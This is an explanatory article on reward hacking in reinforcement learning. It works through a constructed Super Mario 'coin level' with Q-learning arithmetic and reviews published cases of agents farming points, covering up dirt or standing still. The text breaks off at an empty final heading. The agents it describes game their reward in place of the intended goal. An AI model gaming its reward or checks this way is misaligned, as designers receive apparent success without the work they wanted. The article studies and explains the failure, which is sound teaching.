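# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning, explained through an agent that collects coins in Super Mario

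## How does a reinforcement learning agent learn from reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total. It isn't shown the correct action, unlike a program in supervised learning, which studies examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go and backgammon, control robots and choose advertisements, and more recently to make language models better at mathematics and code. Reward hacking is a characteristic failure of the method in which the reward goes up but what the designers wanted doesn't happen. A video game is a convenient way to see how this can happen, because code produces everything in it, including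 the reward.

The example uses *Super Mario Bros.*, a game Nintendo released in 1985. The player steers Mario from left to right past enemies, pipes and gaps, and finishes a level by touching the flagpole at the end.

### Once round the cycle

An official tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, trains a program to play Super Mario and uses the field's standard terms. The *agent* is the learning system that chooses actions. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, including the pipes, mushrooms and enemies, the rules of the game, and any bugs in its code. Mario is also part of the environment, because he is a figure the agent moves, as a chess player moves a knight. By convention, anything the agent cannot change at will is outside the agent, including the code that computes its score.

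Suppose a Goomba, a slow mushroom-shaped enemy, is walking towards Mario. The agent receives an *observation*, here the picture on the screen. Its *policy*, the rule for choosing an action given what it observes, selects the jump button. Over the next few frames, Mario rises and the Goomba passes underneath. The agent then receives a new picture and a *reward*, which is a single number. The reward might be 0 here, because nothing happened that the designers had chosen to reward. The policy then selects another button, and the cycle repeats until Mario dies, runs out of time or touches the flagpole. That ends the *episode*, and the game restarts from the beginning.

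The reward gives the agent very little information. If Mario lands on the Goomba and the reward is 1, that number doesn't show which of the last twenty button presses contributed to it. The picture is also incomplete. It leaves out whatever lies beyond the right edge of the screen, and a single frame doesn't show which way the Goomba is walking. Textbooks therefore distinguish the observation from the *state*, a full description of the environment. The formulas below ignore that difference and use $s$ for what the agent observes.

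### Adding up the rewards

A jump that pays nothing now may put Mario in a place where the next jump pays a lot. For this reason training doesn't aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \cdots$$

$G$ is the return counted from the present moment, $r_1$ is the reward for the agent's next action, $r_2$ is the reward for the action after that, and so on. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay. When $\gamma$ is 0, only the next reward counts, and when it is close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

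Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a recent textbook, sets an exercise with three rewards, 2, 0 and 5, and a discount factor of 0.5. The return is

$$2 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 5 = 3.25.$$

The last reward is the largest of the three, but it adds only 1.25. Another way of playing might earn 4 at once and nothing afterwards. At $\gamma = 0.5$, this second way is better, 4 against 3.25. If $\gamma$ is raised to 0.9, the first way becomes better, because it is then worth $2 + 0.81 \times 5 = 6.05$ and the second is still worth 4. The designers' choice of $\gamma$ can therefore decide which of the two behaviours the agent learns.

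Discounting also keeps the return finite when an episode never ends. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Rewards far in the future count for much less. If the agent presses a button ten times a second, a flagpole one minute away is 600 steps off, and even at $\gamma = 0.99$ the reward there is multiplied by $0.99^{599}$, which leaves about a quarter of one per cent of it.

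### One learning rule in full

Q-learning, which dates from 1989, is one of the simplest rules for turning rewards into behaviour. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of observation and action. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is its current estimate of the return if it takes action $a$ on observing $s$ and makes the best available choices from then on. Q can be read as the "quality" of an action, according to PyTorch. To play, the agent finds the row for the current screen and presses the button with the highest entry.

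Learning consists of correcting the entries. At the start they can hold any numbers at all, for example zeros. After each action the agent changes a single one of them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is what the agent observed, $a$ is the button it pressed, $r$ is the reward it received, and $s'$ is what it observed next. The term $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest entry across all buttons $a'$ in the row for $s'$, so it estimates how well the agent can do from there. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the same as before. The *learning rate* $\alpha$ (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the entry.

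In the bracket, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is a new estimate of the return, made from the reward the agent just received and the table's current estimate of the rewards that follow. Subtracting the old entry gives the error in that entry. The entry rises if the new estimate is higher than the old one and falls if it is lower.

To see how the rule works, suppose Mario is three steps from the flagpole, touching it earns a reward of 1, nothing else earns a reward, and every entry starts at 0. Let $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose the agent presses "right" three times in each run. On the first run, the first two presses change nothing because they earn 0 and lead to screens with entries of 0. The last press earns 1, so its entry becomes $0 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0) = 0.5$. On the second run, the middle press still earns 0, but it now leads to a screen whose best entry is 0.5, so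 its entry becomes $0.5 \times (0.9 \times 0.5) = 0.225$.

| Entry for "right" | Three steps away | Two steps away | One step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After very many runs | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The effect of the reward moves back one step per run, so an action that earns nothing itself can end up with a high entry. This process is slow. In a level of 600 steps, this simple version of the rule would need 600 successful runs before the reward at the flagpole affected the first button press.

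Mathematicians have proved that the entries settle on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. "Correct" here means only that the entries accurately predict the return, which is the sum of whatever numbers the reward code produces. The proof guarantees that the agent will end up maximising that sum, whether the reward was chosen well or badly.

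No table could hold a row for every possible screen of a video game. Modern agents replace the table with a neural network that takes the picture as input and produces an estimate for each button. In 2015 Google DeepMind reported that an agent of this type played 49 Atari games at a level comparable to a professional human games tester. Another family of methods adjusts the policy directly, without these estimates. These methods make an action more probable when it earns more than the recent average and less probable when it earns less. In both families, the reward $r$ determines the direction in which behaviour changes.

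### Exploration, and why paid behaviour repeats

An agent that always pressed the button with the highest entry would never find out whether another button was better, so it has to *explore* by sometimes trying actions that don't currently look best. In the most common method, called ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy), the agent presses a random button with a small probability ε and the button with the highest entry the rest of the time.

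With five buttons and ε = 0.1, the agent presses the leading button 92 per cent of the time, which is 90 per cent by choice plus a fifth of the random presses. It presses each of the other four 2 per cent of the time. These shares are the same however small the lead is, which is why an agent repeats actions that have brought reward. One early reward lifts one entry above its neighbours, so the agent returns to that spot on most of its runs and gets most of its further experience in the area around it. It is likely to find any other rewards nearby, but it spends very little time in places that need a long detour through unrewarded ground.

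Random pressing also rarely gets Mario past difficult obstacles. Suppose he can clear a tall pipe only if the agent holds the jump button for ten steps in a row. An untrained agent that picks one of five buttons at random each step does this about once in ten million attempts ($5^{10}$ is 9,765,625).

### Why designers train on a stand-in

The *intended goal* is what the designers want done, which here is finishing the level. The *true reward* is a reward function that measures this goal exactly. It isn't hard to write for a Mario level, since it can give 1 when Mario touches the flagpole and 0 otherwise. But an untrained agent almost never reaches the flagpole. Run after run ends with a total reward of 0, so the updates leave every entry at its starting value. Researchers call this the sparse reward problem.

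When an agent rarely or never earns the true reward, designers can reward things that happen earlier and more often, such as moving to the right, gaining points or picking up coins. They then train the agent on a *proxy reward*, which stands in for the true one. Standard advice warns against this. In the usual example, a chess program should earn reward only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The advice is sound, but it doesn't help much when an agent has trained for a week without earning any reward.

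In many other tasks, the true reward is unavailable because nobody knows how to write it down. Even simple cases can go wrong. A designer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly might give it a reward of 1 for getting out, with no discounting. A robot that escapes after an hour of wandering then gets the same reward as one that walks straight to the exit, so the reward doesn't encourage it to hurry. The usual fix is to subtract 1 for every step it spends inside. Bista's running example is harder. Drones serve as flying mobile-phone masts, and their reward adds up service quality and subtracts penalties for energy use, collisions and broken safety rules, each with its own weight. If the weight on service is too high, the drones waste their batteries, and if the weight on energy is too high, users get a poor connection. The designer has no formula for "a good phone network" to check the weights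 against. Bista writes that a poor choice can produce behaviour that is "mathematically optimal but practically wrong".

Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, the principle that any goal can be expressed as maximising the sum of a numerical signal. Even if a suitable signal always exists, designers still have to find it, and they mostly do so by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, and adjust the reward if they dislike the result. They judge the result against their intended goal, but the agent is trained only on the reward.

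The Q-learning update has no term for what the designer intended. In the rule, $s$, $a$ and $s'$ record what happened, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are settings, and $Q$ is built up from past rewards. Only $r$ depends on what someone thinks Mario should do, and $r$ is just the number that the reward code returned. If one designer wants the level finished and another wants a high score, but both write the same reward code and start from the same settings and random numbers, they will get the same agent, which may satisfy only one of them.

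Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as reward hacking, but a working definition is getting a high proxy reward in a way that fails the intended goal.

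## What does an agent playing Super Mario do if coins are its reward?

In a Mario level with only one block, a few steps of bare ground and a flagpole, an agent can earn the highest possible reward without ever finishing. This level, called the *coin level* below, is a constructed teaching example, and its numbers come from simple arithmetic, not from an experiment.

Mario starts under a block that never runs out of coins, and the agent has two buttons. If it presses "jump", Mario hits the block, a coin pops out, the agent receives a reward of 1, and Mario lands where he started. If it presses "right", Mario starts walking to the flagpole and has to keep going. The agent receives nothing for the first four steps. On the fifth, Mario touches the flag, the agent receives a bonus $B$, and the episode ends. So the agent's only decision is whether to jump or walk to the flag, and it makes that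 decision each time Mario is under the block.

The intended goal and the true reward are the same as before. The coins and the bonus together are the proxy reward.

The story of a Mario agent that collects coins instead of finishing the level has no clear original source. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) mentions Super Mario when discussing reward hacking, but its example is different: an agent that runs its own code from inside the game. A Packt textbook introduces reinforcement learning with a Mario agent whose task is to collect as many coins as possible before the game ends, so an agent that pursues only coins is doing well. The closest example from a real agent is probably the boat in OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, which went in circles instead of finishing its race.

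Researchers deliberately build toy worlds like the coin level, in which the reward the agent earns differs from the true reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a simulated cleaner on a 5 × 5 grid that earns reward for every cell in which a sensor detects no dirt. The sensor detects no dirt whether the cleaner vacuums it up or covers it with a rug, and covering it is less work than carrying it to the bin. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

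### Staying or walking

Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the bonus is 10. An agent that presses "jump" forever earns 1 at every step, so its return is $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

An agent that walks receives 0, 0, 0, 0 and then $B$, which four steps of discounting reduce to

$$0.9^4 \times 10 = 0.6561 \times 10 = 6.56.$$

Reaching the flag gives ten times as much reward as a coin, but the policy with the highest return stays under the block forever and gets no true reward.

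Perhaps the agent could do both, and fill its pockets before it leaves. If it collects $n$ coins and then walks, its return is

$$G_n = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{\,n+4}B.$$

For $B = 10$ this comes to 6.56 with no coins, 6.90 with one, 8.80 with ten and 9.58 with twenty. It keeps rising towards 10 without reaching it, so collecting one more coin is always better than leaving. The walk is worth $W = \gamma^4 B$ at the moment Mario sets off. Another coin adds a reward of 1 but delays the walk by one step, which reduces its value from $W$ to $\gamma W$. The loss is $(1-\gamma)W$, a tenth of 6.56, or about 0.66. This is less than the reward of 1 from the coin, and the same comparison holds each time Mario lands.

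The agent should leave only when the delay costs more than the coin pays, which means $(1-\gamma)\gamma^4 B > 1$, or

$$B > \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^4} = \frac{1}{0.1 \times 0.6561} = 15.24.$$

Mario never leaves if the bonus is 15, but if it is 16, he sets off at once without taking a single coin. It is never best to collect a few coins and then leave, because taking a coin doesn't change his situation, so if leaving is right after ten coins, it was already right before the first.

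The required bonus depends heavily on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Return from staying | Share of the bonus that survives the walk | Bonus needed for walking to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.0625 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.4096 | 12.21 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.6561 | 15.24 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.9606 | 104.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.9960 | 1,004 |

A higher discount factor gives the future more weight, but this favours the coins over the flag because far more coins lie ahead. At 0.99, the flag keeps 96 per cent of its value on the way, while the value of the stream of coins grows from 10 to 100. Delaying the walk to the flag by one step now reduces its value by only one per cent, so the walk has to be worth more than 100 before the agent loses more by waiting than it gains from a coin. With no discounting and no time limit, no finite bonus is big enough to make the agent head for the flag.

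At a discount factor of 0.5, a very short-sighted agent values all the coins at only 2, but it also values the flag bonus at only a sixteenth of its full amount because the flag is several steps away. The threshold is lowest at a discount factor of 0.8, where it is 12.21, so a bonus of 10 is too small at any discount factor. If the flag were fifty steps away, the threshold would be about 1,750 at 0.9 and 164 at 0.99. In a long level, lowering the discount factor to make the coins less attractive mostly makes the agent place less value on reaching the flag.

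The same problem arises in imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for behaving like a human or machine expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two positions and a goal. The expert steps from the first position to the second, then to the goal. An agent could instead step back from the second position to the first, for no reward, and then earn the reward for the first step again. At a discount factor of 0.99, this detour earns more reward than going straight to the goal unless the reward for the first step is less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the final step. A fully trained reward model in the example gives 0.3 for the first step and 0.477 for the last, a ratio about thirty times that limit.

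*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows how the discount factor, $\gamma$, determines whether an agent gains more by finishing a task or by putting it off. Suppose every step that matches the expert earns the same reward, including the last. An agent one step from the end can finish and collect one more reward, or it can alternate indefinitely between a wrong step, which earns nothing, and a correct one. The loop is worth $\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \cdots = \gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$ times the reward for finishing, which is more than finishing earns if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.618, as it nearly always does in practice. The derivation assumes an ideal reward model that never misjudges a step, but the paper also reports experiments on small grid tasks, such as fetching a key to open a door, in which agents whose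 rewards were always positive failed to complete the tasks.

### What the agent learns first

The analysis so far describes the policy that is best in the long run. An agent starts with a table of zeros, and the order in which it fills in the entries favors the coins early on, largely regardless of how much either option is worth.

In this example, the agent uses the Q-learning rule with a learning rate of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of 10. Its table has six entries: "jump" under the block, and "right" for each of the five steps to the flag. The first jump earns 1, so its entry rises to $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. The jump leads back to the same row of the table, so the second update also includes the expected value of future coins. The new estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.45$, and the entry moves halfway to it, reaching 0.975. The third jump raises the entry to 1.426. Each jump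 closes one twentieth of the remaining gap to 10.

The entries for the walk fill in backward from the last step, one step per walk, as in the earlier three-step example. The first walk raises the last step's entry to 5, and the next three walks raise the entries for the steps before it, working backward, to 2.25, 1.01 and 0.46. The flag's reward first affects the opening step, which the agent has to choose while standing under the block, on the fifth walk, and it raises that entry to only 0.205.

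Five walks take 25 steps of play. In two separate runs, one in which the agent only jumps and one in which it only walks, the entries under the block grow like this:

| Steps of play | "Jump", if the agent only jumps | "Right", if it only walks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.26 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.01 | 0 |
| 20 | 6.42 | 0 |
| 25 | 7.23 | 0.205 |
| 50 | 9.23 | 4.09 |
| 100 | 9.94 | 6.52 |

A learning agent doesn't split its presses so evenly. After the first coin, the entry for "jump" is 0.5 and the entry for the other button is 0. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and two buttons then presses the lower-valued one, which starts it walking toward the flag, only 5 per cent of the time. Its fifth walk therefore comes after roughly a hundred presses, when the entry for "jump" is about 9.9.

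In rare cases, the agent favours the flag at first. When both entries are 0, an agent that breaks ties at random has a 1 in 32 chance of walking five times before it ever jumps, which gives it this temporary preference. Once its entry for walking has settled at 6.56, occasional random jumps pull the entry for jumping towards $1 + 0.9 \times 6.56 = 6.90$, and the fifth of these jumps makes the entry for jumping the larger one.

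When the bonus is large enough, the head start disappears with training too. With $B = 20$, the walk is worth 13.12, and its opening entry passes 10 on the twelfth walk, after about 240 presses under the block. From then on, the agent heads for the flag. A designer who checked after 200 presses would see the agent staying under the block and might conclude that the reward was wrong, even though the agent only needed more training. With $B = 10$, the agent would look exactly the same at that point, but more training would not help.

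*Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018) both describe this slow backward spread of value. *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018) speeds it up by replaying each finished episode from back to front, with a learning rate of 1 inside the episode. Its example is a chain of four positions with one reward at the end. In the coin level, this method would carry the whole 6.56 to the opening step after a single walk. The next coin would then raise "jump" to 6.90, and the faster learning would only get the agent under the block sooner.

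In a full-sized level the flag is also much harder to find. In *Goal-oriented Trajectories for Efficient Exploration*, Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev (2018) trained a standard deep Q-learning agent, which uses a neural network instead of the table, on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It reached the flag five times in five million steps. A version that explored by heading for random points on the screen, instead of pressing random buttons, reached it 31 times. An agent that reaches the flag so rarely may never learn how it compares with the coins.

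A published coin game shows this second kind of trouble by itself. *DeceptiCoins*, introduced in *Deceptive Games* (2018), offers two paths that both lead to a win. One has a few coins close by and the other has more coins further off, and an agent that enters either path can't switch. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) reports that a deep reinforcement learning agent solved the two small levels, though the second took it several times longer, and settled for the poorer path in the third. That agent missed available reward, so it played badly by the game's own score. In contrast, an agent in the coin level with a bonus of 10 finds the highest possible return, but its designer doesn't get the behavior they wanted. DeepMind (2020) describes a similar case, in which a robot arm earned reward for the height of a red block's bottom face and flipped the block over instead of stacking it on the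 blue one.

### A clock, an empty block and a restart

Real levels have time limits. If the coin level has a limit of 400 steps and rewards are not discounted, an agent that jumps throughout earns 400. An agent that jumps 395 times and uses the last five steps to walk earns $395 + B$, so the walk is worth making if $B$ is more than 5.

With a bonus of 10, the agent collects coins for 395 steps, touches the flag as time runs out and earns 405. A bonus of a million wouldn't make it finish sooner, because the bonus is the same at step 400 as at step 5, and Mario collects one fewer coin for each step he leaves earlier. The agent also gets the maximum true reward, which is 1 for touching the flag at any time. This behavior is a problem only if the designer also wanted the level finished promptly, which this true reward doesn't measure.

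To time its exit, the agent has to know how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a game that has two positions. In the first, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1. In the second, it loses 1 at every step until time runs out. The best strategy is to wait until the final step and then jump. An agent can learn this if it sees the remaining time. Otherwise, it can't tell the last step from the first, so its best option is to stay put.

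An agent in the coin level that can't see the clock has the same handicap. If it has to make the same choice every time Mario lands, it can either stay for a reward of 400 or leave at once for $B$. With a bonus of 10, it stays and never finishes the level, whereas an agent that can see the clock finishes late. The agent without the clock leaves only if the bonus is above 400, and then it leaves immediately.

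The same experiments included simulated robots that had to move forward. The agents that saw the time learned to throw themselves forward at the last moment. One that didn't see the time and was trained without discounting learned to stand still and collect the small reward for staying upright.

Now suppose the block holds only 20 coins, the agent can see how many are left, and reaching the flag gives no reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent collects all 20 coins, for a return of 8.78. After that, jumping and walking both earn 0. Both entries for the empty block start at zero and stay there, so the agent has no reason to prefer finishing the level to jumping. What Mario does next depends on how the programmer handles ties. If the code picks at random among equal entries, he will reach the flag within a few steps. If it takes the first button on its list, he may keep jumping under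 the empty block until someone stops the program.

When the block can run out of coins, even a tiny bonus for reaching the flag is enough to make the agent go there. With 20 coins in the block and a bonus of $B = 10$, the agent empties the block, walks to the flag and earns 9.58. The same plan would also have earned 9.58 with an endless block, but there the agent did better by staying for a twenty-first coin.

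One more change concerns what happens after the flag. The return counts an ended episode as a place that pays 0 forever, as Kostrikov and colleagues spell out, so touching the flag closes off all later income. Suppose instead that the level starts again immediately and the agent's rewards keep adding up across restarts. With the endless block back and a bonus of 10, an agent that always walks now earns 10 every five steps, an average of 2 per step against 1 for the coins. Its return is

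$$\frac{6.561}{1-0.9^5} = 16.02,$$

and it ignores the block. The bonus only has to exceed 6.24, and a higher discount factor brings that figure down towards 5, where before it drove the threshold up.

In each row below, the agent plays whatever earns the highest return open to it.

| Version of the coin level | Coins | Return | Level finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless coins, bonus 10, discount factor 0.9 | No limit | 10 | No |
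| Endless coins, bonus 20, discount factor 0.9 | 0 | 13.12 | Yes, at step 5 |
| Endless coins, bonus 20, discount factor 0.99 | No limit | 100 | No |
| 400-step clock, bonus 10, no discounting | 395 | 405 | Yes, at step 400 |
| 400-step clock, bonus 3, no discounting | 400 | 400 | No |
| 400-step clock that the agent can't see, bonus 10, no discounting | 400 | 400 | No |
| 20 coins, no bonus, discount factor 0.9 | 20 | 8.78 | Only by chance |
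| 20 coins, bonus 10, discount factor 0.9 | 20 | 9.58 | Yes, at step 25 |
| Endless coins, bonus 10, discount factor 0.9, rewards continue after a restart | 0 | 16.02 | Yes, every 5 steps |

### What the failure needs

Score farming happens only when the agent can collect a reward repeatedly without getting closer to the goal. Rewarding coins isn't enough to cause it. In the version with 20 coins and a bonus of 10, Mario still reaches the flag even though coins make up most of the return.

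A reward can acquire that property by accident. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent moved around a small garden. The true reward paid for watering each tomato once, but the agent instead received a reward that a program had estimated from 1,800 comparisons between pairs of runs. In many of those pairs, the better run was the one that visited more tomatoes. The comparisons were accurate, but they didn't distinguish visiting more tomatoes from making more visits. The estimated reward therefore paid for every entry into a tomato's cell, including repeat visits, and the agent stayed in a single cell.

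Designers can also prevent an agent from earning the same reward repeatedly. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, Ponnock and Ho (2026) gave their agents a reward of 0.5 for each step to the right and 100 for reaching the flag. They left out the button for moving left, so the agents could not go back and earn reward for covering the same ground twice.

The failure also requires a goal that the agent can't reach often. When the level restarts, the agent can reach the goal often, and the failure disappears even though the block gives as many coins as before. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) find the same two conditions with a different model in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Their world has three positions: a waiting area where the agent spends a long time, a stepping stone where it loses 1 per step, and a goal that gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent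 back to the waiting area. The agent should cross the stepping stone as quickly as it can. But suppose the designer's reward gives a small amount, say a twentieth of $M$, for being on the stepping stone, because it leads to the goal. If the wait is long enough, the agent gets the most of this reward by standing on the stone forever. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, which is the worst possible result in that world.

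They prove that even a slight error of this kind is enough when the goal's reward is large and the wait for it is long. The theorem covers only their three-position world, but they expect richer environments with the same two features to behave the same way. Their case is in one respect more troubling than the coin level, because the stepping stone, unlike Mario's block, lies on the only route to the goal, so a designer would have good reason to reward it.

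The coins the agent can collect in its remaining time must also be worth more than the bonus for reaching the flag. Whether they are depends on the size of the bonus, the discount factor, the distance to the flag and the time left on the clock, so it isn't enough for a designer to check that the flag gives more reward than a single coin.

Finally, staying in the level to collect coins is a failure only if somebody wants the level finished. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes a task with almost the same layout as the coin level. The agent can move back and forth between two positions, earning a reward of 1 at every step until time runs out, or it can step into a third position and end the episode early. The correct behavior in this task is to keep moving back and forth, so an algorithm that heads for the exit fails the test.

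## Have agents trained on real games farmed points in this way?

Agents have farmed points in several real games, most famously in a boat race. No documented Mario agent seems to have stayed in one place to collect coins over and over, as in the coin level. Mario agents have taken detours for bonuses and earned reward for standing still, and one Mario-playing program got stuck on a ledge after taking the four coins there.

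### Coins, blocks and standing still in Mario

Pardo and colleagues ran the Mario experiment whose reward is closest to the coin level's. They trained an agent on the game's own score, divided by 100. A broken brick earned 0.5, an enemy 1, a coin 2, a thrown turtle shell 4, a mushroom 10 and the flag 50. Moving right earned nothing. Dying carried no penalty, but it ended the run, so the agent could earn no more reward. A run could last up to 2,394 steps, and the discount factor was 0.99.

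This reward would favour farming if the level had something to farm, even though the flag is worth 25 coins. If the flag is 300 steps away, discounting cuts its reward from 50 to about 2.5, hardly more than that of a single coin within reach. An endless stream of coins from a block, one every ten steps, would be worth about 21, so the agent would do better to stay there unless the flag were within about 87 steps.

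The first level of *Super Mario Bros.* offers very little to farm. Coins vanish when Mario takes them, and the one brick that holds several coins soon runs out. Turtle shells might be an exception, because Mario can stop a moving shell and kick it again. Pardo and colleagues report no such loop, but they measured total reward and flags reached, not where the points came from.

Many Mario experiments avoid the question by leaving coins out of the reward. *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, a widely used package that connects the game to learning programs, assumes that the aim is to get as far right as possible, quickly and without dying. In the notation of DI-engine's *gym-super-mario-bros* guide, the reward at each step is

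$$r = v + c + d,$$

where $v$ is the distance Mario has moved to the right since the last step, $c$ is a penalty for time passing, and $d$ is −15 if he dies and 0 otherwise. When Mario moves left, $v$ is negative, so pacing back and forth earns nothing and the clock turns it into a loss. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Supermario*, a variant of the same package, reports five separate rewards, one of which is 100 for collecting coins. Anyone who trained an agent on that number alone would come close to running the coin example for real.

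Hong and Wang (2024), in *Personalized Path Recourse*, rewarded an agent heavily for collecting coins. Their method takes a bad run and suggests a better one that still suits a particular player's style. To get players with strong preferences, they made a "coin seeker" by adding 100 to the reward for every coin and a "coin dodger" by subtracting 100. They then took a run in which Mario walks into a Goomba and generated an improved version for each player. In the part they show, the coin seeker's Mario jumps over the Goomba and collects two of the three nearby coins. He has to miss the third because the agent's only actions are "right" and "jump right", which also rules out most kinds of farming. Hong and Wang wanted the coin seeker to favor coins, and they measured how well each route fitted its player's style.

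The most informative test is a recent one. In June 2026, Ponnock and Ho rebuilt World 1-1, the game's first level, as a grid of 212 by 14 tiles. They made a bare version, a version with blocks, and a full version with blocks and 17 enemies. Mario could stand still, move right or jump, and the reward included bonuses that had nothing to do with finishing:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the flagpole | +100 |
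| Dying | −50 |
| Step to the right | +0.5 |
| Standing still | −0.1 |
| Breaking a brick | +1 |
| Hitting a question block | +3 |
| Stomping a Goomba | +5 |

The researchers compared four learning methods. Q-learning is the rule from the worked examples above, SARSA is closely related to it, and DQN is Q-learning with a neural network. Monte Carlo updates only after a run ends, moving the entry for each choice towards the average return that followed it. The researchers trained each method five times, using different random numbers, for 10,000 runs each time. The averages below come from the last 500 runs on the full level.

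| Method | Runs that reached the flag | Bricks per run | Question blocks per run | Enemies per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 94.9% | 4.05 | 5.20 | 3.28 |
| Q-learning | 86.5% | 1.33 | 3.96 | 3.76 |
| SARSA | 84.4% | 1.52 | 3.48 | 3.78 |
| DQN | 76.4% | 0.39 | 4.60 | 1.38 |

The Monte Carlo agent broke three times as many bricks as the Q-learning agent and also finished more often. Ponnock and Ho attribute this to how it learns. After a successful run, the agent credits every choice along the route with everything the run earned later, including the rewards for blocks, so it comes to prefer winning routes with many blocks. The bonuses changed Mario's route, but he still went to the flag.

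One reason is that the bonuses were small and soon used up. At the rates in the table, the Monte Carlo agent earned about 36 bonus points a run. Reaching the flag earns 100 points, and walking to it earns roughly another 94, judging by the totals on the bare level. Broken bricks and stomped Goombas don't come back, and question blocks in the original game are empty after one hit.

The missing left button also mattered, because it kept Mario from covering the same ground twice. Ponnock and Ho left it out because it would have made the problem much larger, and they argued that the reward for reaching the flag would outweigh anything gained by turning back. Some arithmetic supports them. If Mario could step left without a penalty, shuttling back and forth forever would earn 0.5 on every second step, which is worth about 25 at their discount factor of 0.99. Walking straight to the flag is worth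 about 58 from the start of the level, if Mario survives the trip. Early in training he usually doesn't, so an agent with a left button might well have learned to shuttle for a while, and perhaps permanently.

In one case the bonuses helped an agent finish the level. DQN reached the flag in only 10.6 per cent of runs on the bare level, but in 93.4 per cent after Ponnock and Ho added blocks. Their explanation is that DQN learns from a store of past steps, which on the bare level filled up with deaths. The blocks added frequent small successes to learn from. Designers hope for this benefit when they reward something other than the goal, so the coin level shouldn't be taken to show that every such bonus is a mistake.

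Mario agents have had more trouble with standing still than with farming coins. In *Internal Model from Observations for Reward Shaping* (2018), Kimura, Tachibana and colleagues wanted to train an agent without writing a reward by hand. They trained a neural network on 15 videos of skilled people playing the first level, so that it could predict the next picture from the ones before it. Their agent earned more reward the closer the actual next picture was to the prediction, on the assumption that a game is going well if it looks like an expert's.

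The first version failed because Mario could earn reward without leaving his starting position. Enemies appear only when he moves forward, so while he stood there the scene hardly changed and was easy to predict. Kimura and colleagues measured how much reward Mario got for standing at the start and made that the threshold. He then earned reward only when the picture matched the prediction more closely than that. With the threshold in place, the agent learned faster than agents trained on the game's score or on distance.

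### The ledge with four coins

The closest case to the coin story comes from a program that didn't use reinforcement learning. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, briefly recorded himself playing. One program then searched the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for values that tended to rise as he played, such as Mario's position, the level number and the score. A second program played the game by trying many button sequences in an emulator, a software copy of the console, and keeping those that raised those values. It searched for good moves afresh each time instead of learning a policy from rewards.

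In World 1-2, the second level, there is a ledge with four coins that ends in a wall. Mario jumped up and took the coins almost at once, then kept jumping against the wall until time ran out. To get on with the level, he had to turn round and drop down among enemies, which looked bad in the short term. Meanwhile, some of the other values kept creeping up, including a frame counter and the position in the background music.

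Murphy spent about six weekends on this spot. He added a routine that went back and tried to improve earlier stretches of play, but it didn't help. The cause was a bug in how his program weighted the values. Once he fixed it, Mario took the coins, jumped straight back down and finished the level.

Mario then jumped into the first pit of World 1-3. Murphy thinks this may have been the best option the program could find. Dying set Mario back by only one screen, and the number of lives wasn't among the values that counted. At other times during development, the program had settled on pressing no buttons at all, since the counters go up by themselves. Murphy dealt with that by capping how strongly the program could favour any one sequence of button presses and always including some random ones.

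As far as the published record shows, the Mario agent that collects coins forever remains an illustration. Murphy's Mario went for coins but could take each one only once. The stationary Mario of Kimura and colleagues could earn the same reward repeatedly, as in the coin level, but no coins were involved.

### Games in which the points come back

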